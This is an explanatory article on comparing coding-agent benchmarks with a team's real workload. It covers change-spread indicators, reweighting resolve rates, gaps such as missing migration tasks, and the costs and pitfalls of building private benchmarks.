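Suppose two patches each change 100 lines in two files. The first changes 90 lines in one file and 10 in the other, so its entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ÷ log₂ 2, or about 0.47. The second changes 50 lines in each and scores 1. A patch that changes 10 lines in each of ten files also scores 1, so entropy is hard to interpret without the number of files. A patch to a single file always scores 0.

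Five of the seven indicators are fractions of a repository-wide total, so they tend to shrink as the repository grows. A change that reaches 3 of 200 folders has a radius of 1.5%, while one that reaches 3 of 20,000 folders in a monorepo has a radius of 0.015%. A company with a monorepo could therefore conclude that its changes are unusually narrow when it just has more code. Also comparing the number of files, folders and dependent modules would avoid this mistake.

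### What the profile shows about benchmarks and agents

Shayanfar and colleagues calculated the profile for 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite are bug fixes, while most in FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench are new features. Three Claude and three Qwen models then attempted every task, for a total of 14,922 runs.

Every pair of benchmarks differs on at least two of the three groups of indicators, and the two bug-fix benchmarks differ on all three. Some of these differences come from how the benchmarks were built. In FeatureBench, for example, the agent has to restore working code that was deleted, so nearly all of the reference changes are additions and Novelty is close to 1. FeatBench allows only changes inside existing functions, and its Novelty is lower. A team that mostly modifies existing features would learn more from FeatBench,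 although both benchmarks are presented as tests of feature work.

Some of these differences may be small, because the statistical test could detect a gap of only 0.2 standard deviations between two benchmarks' averages. Two bell-shaped distributions that close overlap by 92%.

For all six models, resolved runs tended to involve changes with lower Spread and Centrality. For Novelty, failures were relatively more common in the middle of the range, where a change both adds and removes code. These associations ranged in strength from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy had the strongest association for every model, perhaps mostly because changes to a single file are easier.

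The associations don't show that spread-out or central changes cause agents to fail. Shayanfar and colleagues pooled the five benchmarks, and FEA-Bench supplied 56% of the tasks. If one benchmark had both stricter tests and more central changes, the pooled data would show the same pattern even without any effect from Centrality.

The profile also requires a finished change, so a team can use it to describe past work but not to decide whether to give an agent a new request. It leaves out how hard the project is to build, how clear the request was and how well tests cover the code. A one-line fix has low Spread, but an agent that can't get the project to run may still fail at it.

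### A procedure for a team

A team can combine the profile with records of the things it omits:

1. Decide whose work the score should represent, and over what period. This choice can change the answer a lot. About half of the JetBrains sessions had only one message, so a study of long sessions describes a different mix of work from a study of all sessions.
2. Draw a random sample of recently merged changes. With 200 changes, the margin of error on a kind of work that makes up 30% of the total is about 6 points. Keep changes that had no tests or written request, and count them as gaps, because dropping them would probably make the sample easier than the real work. Merged changes also leave out abandoned attempts and some work on outages, so add examples of those separately.
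3. For each change, record the type of work, the seven indicators, and the number of files and lines changed. Also record the repository's size, the languages, the services needed to run the code, the tests that cover it, and whether the request stated the desired behaviour. Jarmak recommends noting how many repositories the task spans too, since a change in one service may depend on a definition stored elsewhere.
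4. Record the same things for each candidate benchmark, with the same definitions. If a language model assigns the types, have a second model or a person label 100 of the items as a check. Pairs of models agreed on 76% of labels in the JetBrains study, so small differences between mixes may be labelling errors.
5. Compare one property at a time, and list every kind of work that the benchmark lacks. Google's comparison of its own bugs with SWE-bench worked in much this way.
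6. Test rare but dangerous work separately, such as commands that delete data. A benchmark that matches the team's usual mix will contain very little of it.

The number of projects in a benchmark can overstate its variety when one project supplies a large share of the tasks. Kim and colleagues use an effective number of repositories, which is 1 divided by the sum of each project's squared share of the tasks. If one project supplies half of the tasks and ten others supply 5% each, the benchmark has 11 projects, but the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or about 3.6.

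### Reweighting a benchmark score

If a benchmark has the right kinds of work in the wrong proportions, a team can reweight the score. It multiplies the agent's resolve rate on each kind of work by that kind's share of the team's own work, then adds up the results. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of work | Benchmark tasks | Share of team's work | Agent A resolves | Agent B resolves |
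|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 400 | 35% | 90% | 86% |
| New features | 80 | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| Refactoring | 20 | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| Benchmark score | 500 | – | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Reweighted score | – | 100% | 74.5% | 77.6% |

Agent A's reweighted score is 0.35 × 90 + 0.40 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 74.5%, which is 11 points below its benchmark score. Agent B now scores higher than Agent A because it is better at the work this team does most.

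That new ranking is uncertain, though. A quarter of the reweighted score depends on only 20 refactoring tasks, so Agent A's margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 7, and the 3-point gap between the agents could easily be due to chance.

Reweighted scores from real submissions can also be imprecise. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reweighted the results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified so that each of its 12 projects counted equally. Scores moved by up to 12 points, but the top reweighted score, 78.0%, had a 95% interval from 69.4% to 84.6%. Only five of the 45 pairs among the original top ten had a clear winner that didn't depend on the weighting. Equal weighting raises the five smallest projects' combined share of the score from about 8% to 42%, so a few dozen tasks have a large effect on the result.

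Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's bug fixes are as hard as the team's. If the team's fixes are longer or its requests are vaguer, the reweighted score will probably still be too high. Dividing the tasks more finely helps only until the groups become too small. Three types of work, three sizes and three levels of detail in the request make 27 groups, so 500 tasks would average fewer than 19 per group and some groups would probably be empty. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting the reweighted score beside the plain one, not in place of it, which is sensible given these limits.

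### When a kind of work is missing

Suppose a fifth of the team's changes are database migrations, the benchmark has none, and the rest of the team's work keeps the proportions in the table. Agent A's score on the full workload is then 0.8 × 74.5% plus 0.2 times its unknown success rate on migrations. The total is 59.6% if it fails every migration and 79.6% if it completes every one. Reweighting the benchmark's tasks can't narrow this range, because none of them are migrations.

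A team that ignores the migrations and reports 74.5% is assuming that the agent handles them about as well as everything else. Huang would label the comparison "unsupported" instead. Running the benchmark again doesn't help, because more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes the same limit in medical research, when researchers reweight patient data to test a prediction model.

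### Is it better to build a private benchmark?

A private benchmark uses the team's own code, languages and requests, so it avoids many of these mismatches. It costs much more than reweighting, mostly because of the staff time it takes. If an engineer needs three hours to prepare and check each task, 100 tasks take 300 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks. Jarmak adds that real requests may contain passwords, customer data or details of internal incidents, so the team needs permission to collect them and rules about who can see them.

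A team also needs to check the tests. In an early version of Harvest, Jha and colleagues found tests that passed even with an empty patch, which inflated the agents' scores. Jarmak tried a fake agent that only repeated its instructions, and some graders in a large benchmark gave it credit. Running an agent that changes nothing is an easy way to find tasks that give credit for no work.

Private benchmarks, including Harvest and SnowPR, also favour work that is easy to test. Shi and colleagues chose 300 requests that closely matched the real mix, with a total variation distance below 0.03 on every property they measured. They then removed requests that were trivial, duplicated or dependent on private files or internal systems they couldn't recreate, which left 129. The published distances are for the original 300, so the final benchmark may match the real mix less closely.

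A team can check for this bias by comparing the tasks it keeps with those it drops. Kim and colleagues compared the 381 public tasks they selected for their experiment on prompts with the 848 they excluded. The selected tasks were no easier or smaller, and no more concentrated in a few repositories. A company can't compare resolve rates for changes that have no tests, but it can compare their size, type and location.

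A private benchmark is also usually small. At a resolve rate of 70%, a 100-task benchmark has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is too wide to distinguish most leading agents. Like Harvest, it has to be renewed regularly, which makes results harder to compare over time. Jarmak suggests using recent tasks to judge current performance, and keeping a fixed set as well only if the team needs to track a trend.

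For many teams, the best use of a private benchmark is probably to fill the gaps in a public one. In the invented example, the missing migrations left a range of 20 points in the overall estimate. With thirty private migration tasks, a team could measure the agent's success rate on migrations to within about 18 points. Migrations are a fifth of the work, so that uncertainty would add only about 4 points in either direction to the overall estimate.
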